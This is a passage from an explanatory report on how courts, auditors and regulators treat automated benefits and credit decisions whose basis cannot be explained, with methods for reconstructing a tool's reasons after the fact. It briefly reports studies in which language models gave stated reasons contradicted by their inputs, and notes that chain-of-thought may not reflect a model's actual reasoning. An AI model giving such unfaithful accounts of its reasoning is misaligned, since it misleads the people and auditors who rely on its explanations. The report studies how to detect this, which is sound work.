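American federal courts also refuse to supply an agency's missing reasons. The rule comes from two Supreme Court decisions in the same dispute, both called *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* A company's managers had bought its stock during a reorganisation, and the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to approve a plan that let that stock share equally in the new company. The Commission relied on principles it thought earlier court decisions had established. In 1943 the Supreme Court held that those decisions didn't support the order, and that a court must judge an agency's order on the grounds the agency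 invoked. The Commission reconsidered and reached the same result, this time relying on its own experience and its reading of the statute, and the Court upheld the new order in 1947.

Although the rule gained the managers only four years, it serves a purpose when the agency has a choice, because an agency that has to state an honest reason may find that it doesn't have one. American courts apply the rule less strictly when the agency has no choice. In *Morgan Stanley Capital Group v. Public Utility District No. 1* (2008), the Supreme Court said that a result the law required should not be overturned because the agency had given a different rationale for it.

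In England and Wales, the High Court must refuse relief if it appears highly likely that the outcome for the applicant would not have been substantially different without the conduct complained of. Parliament added this rule in 2015 as section 31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act 1981, and the court can disregard it only for reasons of exceptional public interest. English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but some statutes require them, and courts sometimes do too, as a matter of fairness.

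An American judge applying the "necessary" test can usually see from the statute whether the agency had a choice. The English "highly likely" test requires the judge to predict what an official would have done, which is close to the reconstruction that the Canadian judges declined to attempt in the nuclear case. A good track record would be useful evidence for that prediction, so the audit of 300 correct recommendations might help the benefits office more in England than in Canada.

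### The European Union: the procedure "actually applied"

EU data protection law gives people a right to information about an automated decision, and a plausible explanation may not satisfy it. The main ruling is case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated assessment of her creditworthiness by Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good.

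In the dispute that followed, an Austrian court made a final ruling that the company had breached the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) because it had neither given CK meaningful information about the logic involved nor sufficiently explained why it couldn't. The court responsible for enforcement then had to decide what the company must disclose. According to the Swiss website cdbf.ch, the Administrative Court of Vienna thought that CK should receive at least the data processed, the mathematical formula behind the score and certain concrete values.

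By contrast, the Court of Justice of the European Union requires the company to describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of their personal data it used and how, according to the court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). An algorithm alone isn't a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. It could be more appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the household with an income of 2,150 might learn that the tool would have recommended a grant at 1,990.

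This differs from the Canadian approach because of the word "actually". If the benefits tool relies on the paper form, a sentence about income gives a valid ground for the refusal but doesn't describe the procedure applied. The suggested comparison would also be false, because the tool would still recommend refusal at 1,990 if the claim came in on paper. So to answer such a request safely, an office has to find out what the tool did, rather than find the legally correct reason and attribute it to the tool.

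A supplier's trade secrets don't remove the duty to give reasons. If Dun & Bradstreet believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give the allegedly protected material to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests on each side. Member states can't have a rule that generally excludes access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

The right is narrower than *Vavilov*, however. It covers automated decisions, and the benefits office will say that its caseworkers decide. That answer is weak if they nearly always follow the tool, given how the Court treated the lender and the credit agency in *OQ v Land Hessen*. Somebody also has to exercise the right, so an empty reason field isn't in itself a breach, but it becomes a serious problem once a household asks for an explanation and the office can't reconstruct one. And the dispute was about what CK was entitled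 to know, so the ruling didn't give her the phone contract, and it wouldn't turn the office's refusal of benefits into a grant.

### Article 86 and the 2026 Omnibus

A caseworker's involvement matters less under Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*, because the article covers decisions that an organisation bases on a tool's output. The tool must be a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the tool's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR applies instead where it does.

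Annex III's list of high-risk uses includes access to essential services. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk. A provider can classify a listed tool as not high-risk if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, but a tool that recommends refusing benefits would be hard to fit into that exception.

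As worded, Article 86 seems to require less explanation of the tool itself than the GDPR ruling does. The office could truthfully explain that the tool recommended refusal, that a caseworker reviewed the claim and that the income was over the limit, even if nobody knew why the tool had made that recommendation.

Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, which *Article 113*, as amended, keeps as the Act's general starting date. The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation that took effect in July 2026, gave many organisations more time, but the adopted text postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a later chapter. Those sections contain the rules for classifying high-risk systems, the requirements for those systems (including logging) and the duties of the companies and bodies that supply and use them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list,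 and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes the same split.

It is doubtful whether the benefits household can use the right today. Article 86 applies to high-risk systems, but Article 6, which determines when a system is high-risk, is among the postponed rules. The household could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

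Article 111(2) is probably a bigger obstacle. If a high-risk system was already on the market or in service before the Chapter III date, the Act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Read literally, the provision covers the whole Act, including Article 86, so an office whose tool is already running could argue that it owes no explanation under the Act for several years. An auditor who reports a breach of Article 86 now would be taking a position on an unsettled question, but it would be wrong to write that the Omnibus had postponed Article 86.

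The GDPR duty doesn't depend on any of these dates. In August 2026 the European Parliament was still considering a separate proposal to amend the GDPR, as Kowalski notes, so the duty may change.

### Credit refusals in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that turns down an applicant to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant about the right to ask for them. A lender can't meet the requirement to give reasons by saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards.

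The official commentary on the regulation also requires the reasons to describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. It gives the example of the age of the applicant's car. If that was a principal reason for the refusal, the lender must disclose it, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant. If a bank's model had learned the benefits tool's shortcut, the bank would have to give a reason something like "application submitted on paper", which would presumably make it want to replace the model.

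A lender that refuses credit would have to give its reasons even if it could prove that the applicant would have defaulted. If it doesn't know what its model relied on, it can't give those reasons reliably.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, applied these duties to AI in two circulars. In Circular 2022-03, it took the position that a lender must give specific reasons even if its algorithm is too complex or opaque to yield them easily. In Circular 2023-03, it warned lenders not to pick the closest reason on the sample checklist if it isn't the real one. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so anyone relying on either circular should first confirm its status. An auditor of a lender can usually do without the circulars, because they only set out the Bureau's reading, and the duty to give specific and accurate reasons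 comes from Regulation B and its commentary.

### What this means for a correct refusal

The household with an income of 2,150 has a weak case in most courts, assuming that the benefit rules leave no discretion and don't require written reasons. In Canada, the office could argue that its sparse record is enough because the claim form gives the income, the rules give the limit, and, unlike in the nuclear case, there is no difficult phrase to interpret. If a judge still found the refusal unreasonable, the office could ask the court not to send back a claim that it would have to refuse again. An English court would almost certainly have to deny relief, and an American court reviewing an agency would have good grounds for letting the refusal stand.

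If a statute requires written reasons, the office has broken it with every refusal in the sample, regardless of what a court would do about any one of them. The auditor should first check whether there is such a requirement, because the answer doesn't depend on how the tool works or on whether the household would have won.

Suppose an office refused a claim because it treated two adults at one address as one household, which put their joint income over the limit. The auditor worked through the rules and agreed, but another careful person might not have. The claim form shows the address and both incomes, but nothing on file shows why the office thought the two adults lived as one household. A Canadian court would be unlikely to supply the missing reason, and an American court applying *Chenery* shouldn't. Either would probably send the claim back despite the auditor's agreement, because the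 decision was the office's to make. In England, the office would have to persuade the judge, without any record of its reasoning, that it would very probably have reached the same view.

In an EU country, both households could also ask how the tool had used their data, if its recommendation in effect decided the claim. Having made the right decision would not help the office answer them. The office could easily answer the first household if the tool compares income with a stored limit, but it may struggle to answer either household if the tool is a neural network trained on past claims.

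The sample contains about 45 refusals, so the auditor can sort them by hand into those that the rules settle and those that required judgment. If nine required judgment, that would suggest roughly 600 such refusals among the year's 3,000, with a wide margin of error. A court would be most likely to send these back, even though the office decided them correctly.

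## Where audit and supervisory standards accept testing instead of an explanation

Courts want the benefits office to justify its decision about a household. Financial auditors, bank supervisors and medical regulators instead ask whether anyone had good grounds for relying on the software, and they will often accept test results when nobody can explain how it reached its output. Their standards don't bind a benefits office, but they show what records it could keep if its tool can't give the basis for a recommendation.

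The auditor's 300 files don't show why the tool recommended granting or refusing each claim. They also don't show why the office thought the tool was dependable, for instance who tested it, on which claims and with what results. An office that can't explain its tool can still record why it relies on the tool, and these standards mostly call for that record.

### US financial audit: a file that an outsider can follow

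In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for the auditors of listed companies. Its *AS 1215* covers the files those auditors keep, and an amended version takes effect on 15 December 2026. The standard defines audit documentation as the written record of the basis for the auditor's conclusions. It has no special rule for AI tools, so the same definition applies whatever software the auditor used.

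Paragraph .06A of the amended text contains the main test. The file must let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the engagement understand what procedures the team performed, when and how extensively it performed them, what the results were, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The file must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. An experienced auditor knows how audits work and has studied the company's industry, so the file needn't explain accounting, but it must make sense without help from the people who wrote it.

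Suppose the benefits auditor worked under this standard and had used her own AI tool to check the 300 claims. A note reading "tool checked 300 claims, no errors" would give the result but wouldn't show an outsider what the tool had compared. She would need to identify the claims, describe the check and show why she trusted the tool, perhaps by reworking some claims by hand. She probably wouldn't need to explain how the tool's network arrived at each answer. If the tool had marked some recommendations as wrong and she had overruled it, she should record that too, because auditors must keep information that contradicts their final conclusions on significant issues.

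How much an auditor writes should depend partly on how much judgment the work takes. The PCAOB also tells auditors to consider whether a reader could readily work out the conclusion from the procedures and evidence on file. A reader can see that a monthly income of 2,150 exceeds a limit of 2,000, but a shared address doesn't by itself show that two adults form one household, so an auditor who agreed that they do should write down why.

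Paragraph .09 deals with gaps that come to light late. The team has to complete its file within 14 days of the release of the auditor's report. The auditor may realise after that, because documentation is missing or for some other reason, that the team may have skipped a procedure, lacked evidence or reached the wrong conclusion. She then has to work through these steps:

1. She determines whether the team performed sufficient procedures, obtained sufficient evidence and reached appropriate conclusions.
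2. If it did, she demonstrates this with persuasive other evidence. An oral explanation isn't enough by itself, though it can clarify written evidence.
3. If she succeeds but the documentation is inadequate, she considers what to add. Each addition must carry its date, the name of the person who prepared it and the reason for adding it. She may not delete anything.
4. If she can't demonstrate it, she turns to a separate standard, AS 2901, on deficiencies that come to light after the auditor has issued a report.

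A correct opinion on the accounts isn't enough to pass the second step. If the auditor can't show that her team did the work, she still has a deficiency to deal with. By the same standard, the benefits tool's 300 correct answers would show that its conclusions were appropriate, but not that they were based on the right evidence.

The PCAOB lets an auditor produce written evidence after the deadline, which makes it less strict than the Canadian court that refused to rely on a civil servant's affidavit in the nuclear case. But the evidence has to show what the team did at the time. By this standard, a test report from before the benefits tool went live would help the office, but a phone call in which a supplier's engineer says the tool checks income would not.

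Many other countries use ISA 230, the international standard on audit documentation, or a version of it. It also requires that an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit be able to understand the file, including the significant judgments behind the conclusions. The UK version is ISA (UK) 230, and the UK regulator has published guidance on how to meet it when an audit team uses AI.

### UK financial audit: an explanation when the auditor needs one

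*AI in audit* (2025), published by the regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, describes what audit firms should document about their AI tools, but it isn't prescriptive, and firms only have to meet the requirements of the underlying standards. It treats explainability as how well people can understand a tool's behaviour or decisions, whether or not they can follow its inner workings. For a neural network, an appropriate explanation may be an approximate, after-the-fact account of how the inputs influence the outputs.

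The guidance gives an invented example in which a firm audits a listed retailer and uses AI to look for fraud in the retailer's journals, the entries that record transactions in the accounts. The tool flags entries that look unusual compared with the rest. If the firm chooses a deep learning model, whose workings people can't readily follow, it adds techniques that estimate which features of an entry contributed most to the flag.

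In the example, the tool flags a group of entries because their values are uncommon for entries with that description posted at that time. The team checks the values and finds them correct. Because the flag depended on the description, the team then checks unflagged entries that share it and finds that these have the wrong description, though the transactions themselves are genuine. If the team had received only a list of flagged entries, it would have confirmed the values and might well have stopped there.

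The explanation is useful in this example because the auditors can use it to decide what to investigate next. The FRC expects less when they can check an output directly. In its example, an auditor uses a language model to research a company's environment and checks all its outputs against the sources cited. She may not need to document as much about the tool, because the checking makes her use of AI less important. The benefits auditor did something similar when she worked through all 300 claims. The caseworkers may have checked the claims too, but the files don't show it, so the office couldn't make the same argument.

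The FRC separates what a firm can document centrally from what belongs on an individual audit file. The central record can explain why the firm chose the model, why it is confident that the tool works, and how it made the tool explainable enough. The audit file would normally give the tool's version, the data or prompts the team entered, the reasons for thinking the tool suitable, and what the team did with the output. The more widely a firm uses a tool, the more it can document centrally.

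This arrangement would suit the benefits office. Its files already list the tool's version, so one central record of how that version performed in tests could justify relying on it in all 20,000 claims. If the supplier wouldn't disclose how it had built the tool, the office could seek independent assurance that the tool works as intended, as the FRC suggests for audit firms. A tool that the supplier updates continuously, without version numbers, would be harder to document. The FRC expects a firm using such a tool to record how it ensures the tool remains appropriate.

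### A good output from a bad method

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) followed in March 2026 and covers language models and agents. It divides the risks to the quality of an audit into three categories:

- **Deficient output:** the tool gets something wrong, for example by inventing a fact or leaving one out.
- **Misuse of output:** the output is appropriate, but somebody misinterprets it or uses it wrongly. An auditor might take a summary of the leases in some contracts for a summary of the whole contracts.
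- **Non-compliant methodology:** the firm's approved way of working fails to meet auditing standards, even though the output is appropriate and staff use it as instructed.

The benefits office may have a problem of the last kind. All 300 recommendations are right, and the caseworkers may have used them as the office intended. But if a statute requires a written reason for each refusal, the office's procedure still breaks the law, and a more accurate tool would not fix that.

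In the FRC's example, an AI procedure may examine every transaction where a traditional audit would examine a sample, but its results for each transaction may be less conclusive. The two kinds of evidence are hard to compare, so a firm may credit the tool with more assurance than it gives. The FRC doesn't require the new procedure to be as persuasive as the one it replaces, as long as the firm doesn't overstate its persuasiveness and the whole audit meets the standards.

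Before staff use a tool, audit firms often certify it by evaluating its inputs, design and internal logic and by testing its outputs. With a language model from an outside supplier, a firm usually can't obtain the training data and may not be able to evaluate the internal logic. The FRC says this "does not inherently preclude the use of the component", but may affect what testing the firm does and how much. Testing the outputs may therefore matter more than it does for some other tools.

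The FRC suggests testing ordinary uses, edge cases and known weaknesses. It also suggests using a diverse range of cases, because it can be hard to predict where an opaque tool will do badly. The auditor's random sample covers ordinary claims well but rare ones poorly. To certify its tool this way, an office would also have to seek out claims from unusual households and invent difficult ones to test.

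How much testing a firm needs depends on what people do with the output. In one of the FRC's invented cases, a language model summarises a company's board minutes, and the auditor reads the minutes as well. The firm therefore tolerates more errors in its tests than it would if nobody read the minutes. In the other case, a tool scores contracts for the risk of misstated revenue, and auditors test those that score above a threshold. Nobody reviews the scores contract by contract, so the firm depends much more on its earlier tests. The auditors can still see which risk indicators each contract showed, because these affect what they test, and they record them on the audit file.

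Some of this reasoning transfers poorly to benefits. The FRC accepts that a firm may tolerate a higher risk of faulty AI output if the procedure still reduces the overall risk of a wrong audit opinion by more than the alternatives would. That makes sense for an opinion on a company's accounts as a whole, where other procedures may catch what the tool misses. But if the office wrongly refuses a household's claim, the tool's accuracy on other claims does not help that household.

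The FRC also suggests that a tool could display its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model produces before an answer, to help users interpret its output. This text may help an auditor understand what the output means, as the FRC intends, but it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer, so she shouldn't file it as a reliable record of the basis for the output.

### US banking: benchmarks and outcomes

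In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other US banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. The new guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers complex quantitative methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. A statistical credit score would be a typical example.

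Banks generally validate a model before they first use it. This includes assessing its conceptual soundness by examining and documenting its design, assumptions and data, and the developers' tests. It may be important to evaluate the theory behind some models. For others, the agencies say it may be more practical to use measures of interpretability or to benchmark the model against other models. A bank could therefore support a model's soundness partly by comparing it with other models, even if the bank could not say why the model gave a particular applicant a low score.

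Benchmarking can be misleading, though. If the benefits office compared its tool with a rival product and they agreed on nearly every claim, the reason might only be that both suppliers had trained their tools on the same past decisions, from which both could have learned to refuse claims made on the old paper form. For claims that the rules settle mechanically, a simple program that applies those rules would be a better benchmark, because it doesn't learn from past decisions.

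Validation also includes outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what happened. A bank can wait to see which borrowers default, but a benefits office has no comparable event to wait for, so somebody has to work out the right answers, as the auditor did. The bank then keeps monitoring the model because its customers, products or data may change. A benefits office that did the same might soon notice a fall in accuracy after it abolished its paper forms.

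The agencies warn that even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it. The pneumonia network would carry the same risk if a hospital used it to decide who could go home.

Even when a supplier keeps its code, data or methods secret, Federal Reserve guidance considers it sound practice for a bank to understand the product's design, data and performance, and to check its results over time. The guidance has only a short passage on documentation, which says that adequate records support good risk management. Unlike the PCAOB's standard, it does not call for records that would let an experienced auditor understand the work.

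The guidance isn't enforceable, so an auditor should be careful about citing it as a standard. The agencies say that a bank won't face supervisory criticism for failing to comply, although they may act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. The auditor could compare a bank's practice with the guidance but couldn't report a departure from it as a breach in itself.

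The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, because they are new and changing fast. Banks must choose suitable controls for those tools under their own risk management. The guidance excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them as well. If a bank owned the benefits tool, the guidance would cover a conventional neural network trained to classify past claims, but not a language model that read each claim and wrote a recommendation, or a program that compared income with a stored limit. The simple program hardly needs such guidance, because anyone can read its rules, but the language model needs testing at least as much as the neural network does.

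A bank could follow the model guidance closely and still be unable to give an applicant the reasons it owes under Regulation B.

### US medicine: a basis to review, or evidence that the device works

American law on medical software comes closest to offering a choice between explanation and testing. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, which frees it from device regulation. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains the four criteria for this exclusion. Three of them require that the software not analyse medical images or signals, such as those from an ECG, that it work with medical information, and that it support a health professional's decision without directing it.

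The fourth criterion is the one that concerns explanation. The maker must intend the software to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when she decides about a patient. The FDA recommends four things for meeting this criterion, though its guidance isn't binding and a maker can use other means:

- a statement of the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
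- a list of the medical information it needs, with instructions on how to obtain it and how good the data must be
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies
- relevant information about the individual patient, including anything missing or unexpected in the data

The FDA counts evidence of how well the software performs as part of the basis for a recommendation. A doctor should be able to use that evidence to judge whether the software is likely to work for her own patients.

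Performance figures alone don't meet the criterion. One of the FDA's examples is a product that uses a patient's records, including the latest mammogram report, to list options for follow-up. Its algorithm was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and the maker provides a summary of the algorithm's performance. The product fails the criterion because the doctor can't tell what information from the record it considers or which variables most influenced its recommendations. The doctor also lacks details about the development and validation data that would show whether the results apply to her patients.

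In another example, a tool ranks treatments for depression by analysing a database of clinical studies. It clearly identifies the patient information it uses, but it fails because it doesn't provide the full reports of the studies or show which most closely match the patient.

Software for urgent decisions does not meet the FDA's standard, however good its explanation, because the agency thinks a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the FDA still hasn't made clear when a decision counts as time-critical.

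Failing the criterion doesn't by itself keep a product off the market. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that software outside the exemption is subject to regulation as a medical device. Its maker must then meet the rules for devices, unless the FDA has chosen not to enforce them for that kind of product. The statute, published on govinfo as *Classification of devices intended for human use*, sorts devices into classes by the controls that can provide reasonable assurance of their safety and effectiveness.

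The evidence a maker needs depends on the device's class. For many devices that require FDA review, the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The highest-risk class generally needs approval based on scientific evidence of safety and effectiveness, often from clinical studies. The FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) recommends what documentation to include in a required premarket submission for software. The statutory test is about safety and effectiveness, so a device may pass even if no doctor can follow how it reaches a recommendation.

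A government could regulate benefits tools in a similar way. An office could use a tool without prior approval if the tool showed caseworkers the income it had read, the limit and the rule it applied. A tool that showed only "refuse" would need independent testing first. This approach would share a weakness with the medical scheme. The fourth criterion requires that a professional can review the basis for a recommendation, so a product can meet it even if busy doctors seldom do so.

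### The office's grounds and the auditor's own file

The office would be in a different position under each regime if its tool couldn't show its basis:

| Rules borrowed from | What the office would need on file | What it has after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| US financial audit | A written record of the checks behind its reliance on the tool, clear enough for an experienced outsider | The claims, the tool's version and the caseworkers' names, but no record of any check before the audit |
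| UK financial audit | A central record of tests suited to how staff use the output, and a short note on each file | The version on each file, but no central record of tests |
| US banking | An assessment of the tool's design, perhaps with benchmarks, and continuing analysis of outcomes (recommended, not enforceable) | Correct outcomes for 300 claims from one year |
| US medical software | Evidence of safety and effectiveness suited to the class of device, normally before marketing | Evidence of accuracy on 300 claims, obtained when the tool was already in use |

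The right-hand column is based only on what the auditor found in the files. The office may well keep other records centrally, so she should ask for the supplier's test reports, notes from any trial and the tool's written approval.

Her working can't replace those records for decisions issued before the audit, though the office can use it to decide whether to keep the same version. If the office has no earlier evidence, she can criticise it for relying on an untested tool, or at least for failing to record the tests, without disputing any of the 300 recommendations.

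The auditor also has to document her own conclusions. If she reported that all 300 recommendations were correct but kept no working, her finding might be correct, but it too would lack a recorded rationale. The PCAOB would expect her to identify the claims she inspected and record who did the work and when. She should also keep her calculation for each claim and explain her view wherever the rules left room for judgment. Another auditor could then check her reference answers without knowing how the tool works.

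## Reconstructing the basis after the fact

A household with a monthly income of 2,150 sent in its claim on paper and was refused. The income limit was 2,000, so the refusal was correct, but the auditor still doesn't know whether the tool based its output on the income or on the fact that the claim was on paper. She may be able to find out by running the tool again.

The auditor first secures everything the tool worked from, then reruns the claim unchanged, and then changes one input at a time to see what alters the recommendation. She should use a method meant to explain the output only after these steps, so that she has results to check the explanation against.

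### Securing the inputs and the version

Before running anything, the auditor asks the office and the supplier to stop deleting records connected with the claim. The file contains the claim form and the tool's version. She also needs the settings, such as the score at which the tool recommends refusal, and the data as the tool received it. A scanner may have read "2,150" as "2,750", and the paper form wouldn't show that.

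If the tool is a language model, she also needs the full prompt, including any standing instructions from the supplier, and every document the tool retrieved. For example, if it looked up the income limit in an online rulebook that the office has since updated, she needs the old version to test the same case.

aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the AI Act, suggests logging each output with its metadata and giving datasets and training runs unique identifiers, so that somebody can later trace how the supplier produced the model. In the UK, guidance from the data protection regulator, ICO's *Documentation*, suggests that organisations document how they track each update to a model. They can then explain how a particular version reached a decision and why another version might have decided differently.

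The material secured at this step limits what the later steps can prove, though it proves nothing about the basis by itself. If the supplier has retired the version and kept no copy, the auditor can only test how its successor treats the claim. A model's name alone does not identify the version. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 through an online service and got very different results from an earlier study. Young suggests as one possible explanation that the model behind the name may have changed in the meantime.

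### The AI Act's logging duties

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep some of this material. *Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the organisation using it monitor its operation.

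None of these purposes requires a reason for an individual output. The Act sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems: the period of each use, the reference database, the input data that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. A system could log all of this without recording why it matched one face and not another. A benefits tool could likewise comply with Article 12 by recording every claim, version and recommendation, but no reasons. Verma and colleagues note that the Act doesn't prescribe any technique for achieving explainability in audits.

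Article 26(6), as given in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires the user to keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. This applies only to logs under the user's control. If the supplier hosts the tool, the office may not control the logs. Article 16(e), reproduced in *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires the provider to keep whatever logs it controls. An auditor may therefore have to ask both the office and the provider for logs.

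The six-month minimum is short for this kind of audit. If the office deleted each log after six months, about half of the year's logs would be gone when the auditor arrived in December. The office could hardly argue that six months was appropriate if households had a year to appeal.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed both duties until at least December 2027. For now, the auditor can recommend that a benefits office keep such logs but can't report their absence as a breach of these two articles.

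*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that ordinary system logs won't satisfy Article 12 where people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which a list of inputs and outputs doesn't reveal. That seems right, but a log that did reveal these failures would mainly help the auditor examine the caseworker's part in the decision. It might show that the caseworker never opened the payslips, but the auditor still wouldn't know why the tool recommended refusal.

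### Rerunning the claim unchanged

The auditor next runs the original version of the tool on the unedited stored claim. If it recommends refusal again, she knows that the material she has secured is enough to produce the output, but not which part of it mattered. She needs this step because, if the unedited claim can produce either recommendation, a different result after an edit may have nothing to do with the edit.

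Language models may give a different answer when rerun, because they often choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and at temperature zero the model should always choose the most likely word. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, ran small open-weight models at temperature zero and got the original choice in all 1,264 unedited reruns.

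An auditor can't always choose the temperature. In the experiments of *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 could run only at temperature 1, while every other model ran at zero. *From Plausible to Actionable* adds that a model's explanations can vary between runs along with its answers, and concludes that nobody should treat a single run as definitive evidence of faithfulness.

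If the tool samples its outputs, the auditor has to run the claim many times and report the share of refusals. Even 20 refusals in 20 runs leave some doubt, since a tool that would grant this claim one time in ten has about a 12% chance of refusing it all 20 times. If the runs split 16 to 4, the tool is inconsistent on this claim, and the original refusal was partly luck. If all 20 runs recommend a grant, something is probably missing from the stored material, perhaps the old rulebook, and the auditor should look for it before going on.

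### Changing one thing at a time

The auditor can now change the income to 1,990, leave everything else alone, and run the claim again. Then she restores the income, changes the form from paper to online, and runs it once more. If only one of these edits turns the refusal into a grant, the recommendation depended on the detail she changed in that edit. This is the most informative step in the procedure, because it shows directly what the output depends on, and she doesn't have to trust anyone's account of how the tool works.

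She also needs an edit that shouldn't matter, such as a different reference number. Rastogi's experiment shows why. Each model chose among several candidates with short profiles, then named one it had rejected and what was missing from its profile. One model rejected a film because its profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence with the missing fact and asked again. As a control, Rastogi also tried an irrelevant sentence of about the same length in the same place.

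In the main comparison, with three models and four candidates, the missing fact moved the choice to the edited candidate more than the irrelevant sentence did (odds ratio 3.57, interval 1.54 to 8.26). The effect was not statistically significant with three other models, or with six candidates. The clearest result came with six candidates, where the same irrelevant sentence moved the choice more when Rastogi put it in the rejected candidate's profile than in the profile of one the model hadn't mentioned. So an edit can change a language model's choice even when its content is irrelevant, and an auditor without a control might mistake that change for evidence of the model's reasons.

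Rastogi also found that in about 32% of the specific rejections, the model's stated reason was that the profile lacked something it actually contained. An auditor can catch this kind of false reason by reading the input, without rerunning the model.

Changing one input at a time can mislead the auditor if the tool had two sufficient grounds for its decision. If the income and the paper form were each enough for a refusal, changing either one alone would not alter the result, and she would wrongly conclude that neither matters unless she also changed both at once. Ten fields with two values each already give 1,024 combinations, so she has to choose which fields to change together.

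Edits can also produce claims that no household would send. If the auditor lowers the income on the form but leaves payslips showing 2,150, the tool may react to the contradiction, so she has to change the fact wherever it appears. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by comparing a model's answers on real records that differed in at most two features. They had noticed that an earlier editing method produced medically inconsistent patients. The benefits office has 20,000 claims a year, so the auditor may well find a household much like this one that applied online.

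Even a clear result shows only what this version of the tool depended on for this claim. Tests across many cases are needed to show whether the tool treats other claims the same way.

### Attribution and counterfactuals in numbers

Some tools take hundreds of inputs, too many to vary them all. Feature attribution, which divides the credit for an output among the inputs, can suggest which ones to test. *Vision* (2026), a paper on making AI agents interpretable, describes a sensible approach in which attribution proposes candidate features and tests with altered inputs check whether those features causally affect the output. The paper measures the effect as E‖f(x) − f(x′)‖, the average distance between the output on an original input x and the output on an altered input x′. If a large change in the supposedly important factor barely changes the output, the explanation is unfaithful. The paper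 also acknowledges that both the attribution and the altered inputs are approximate in practice.

Suppose the benefits tool gives each claim a refusal score from 0 to 100 and recommends refusal at 50 or more. The auditor runs the household's claim in four versions:

| | Income 1,990 | Income 2,150 |
|---|---|---|
| Online form | 10 | 30 |
| Paper form | 40 | 80 |

The real claim is in the bottom right, with a score of 80. To divide the credit between income and form, she can start from the online claim at 1,990, which scores 10, and make the two changes in turn. If she raises the income first, the score rises by 20, and switching to paper adds another 50. If she switches to paper first, the score rises by 30, and raising the income adds another 40. Averaging over the two orders gives income 30 points and the form 40, for the full difference of 70.

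These averages are called Shapley values, and the widely used attribution method SHAP is based on them. By this measure, the form mattered more than the income.

But the answer depends on the starting point. Suppose most households claim on paper, and the auditor instead uses a paper claim at 1,990 as her reference. That claim differs from the real one only in income, so income now gets all 40 points of the difference and the form gets none. Another kind of method changes each number slightly. If the score is still 80 at an income of 2,140, that method gives income no credit. The arithmetic is correct in each case, but the methods measure different things, and "the most important factor" could refer to any of them.

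Krishna and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that explanation methods can disagree about the same model, and Rastogi still treats this as a known problem. An office could exploit the disagreement by trying several methods and filing the explanation that put income first. The auditor should therefore ask which method the office used, whether it tried any others, and what reference it compared the claim with.

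A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the input that would have changed the output. The table gives two for this household. At an income of 1,990, the paper claim would have scored 40, and the tool would have recommended a grant. If the household had claimed online, the claim would have scored 30, and the tool would also have recommended a grant, even though the household's income was over the limit.

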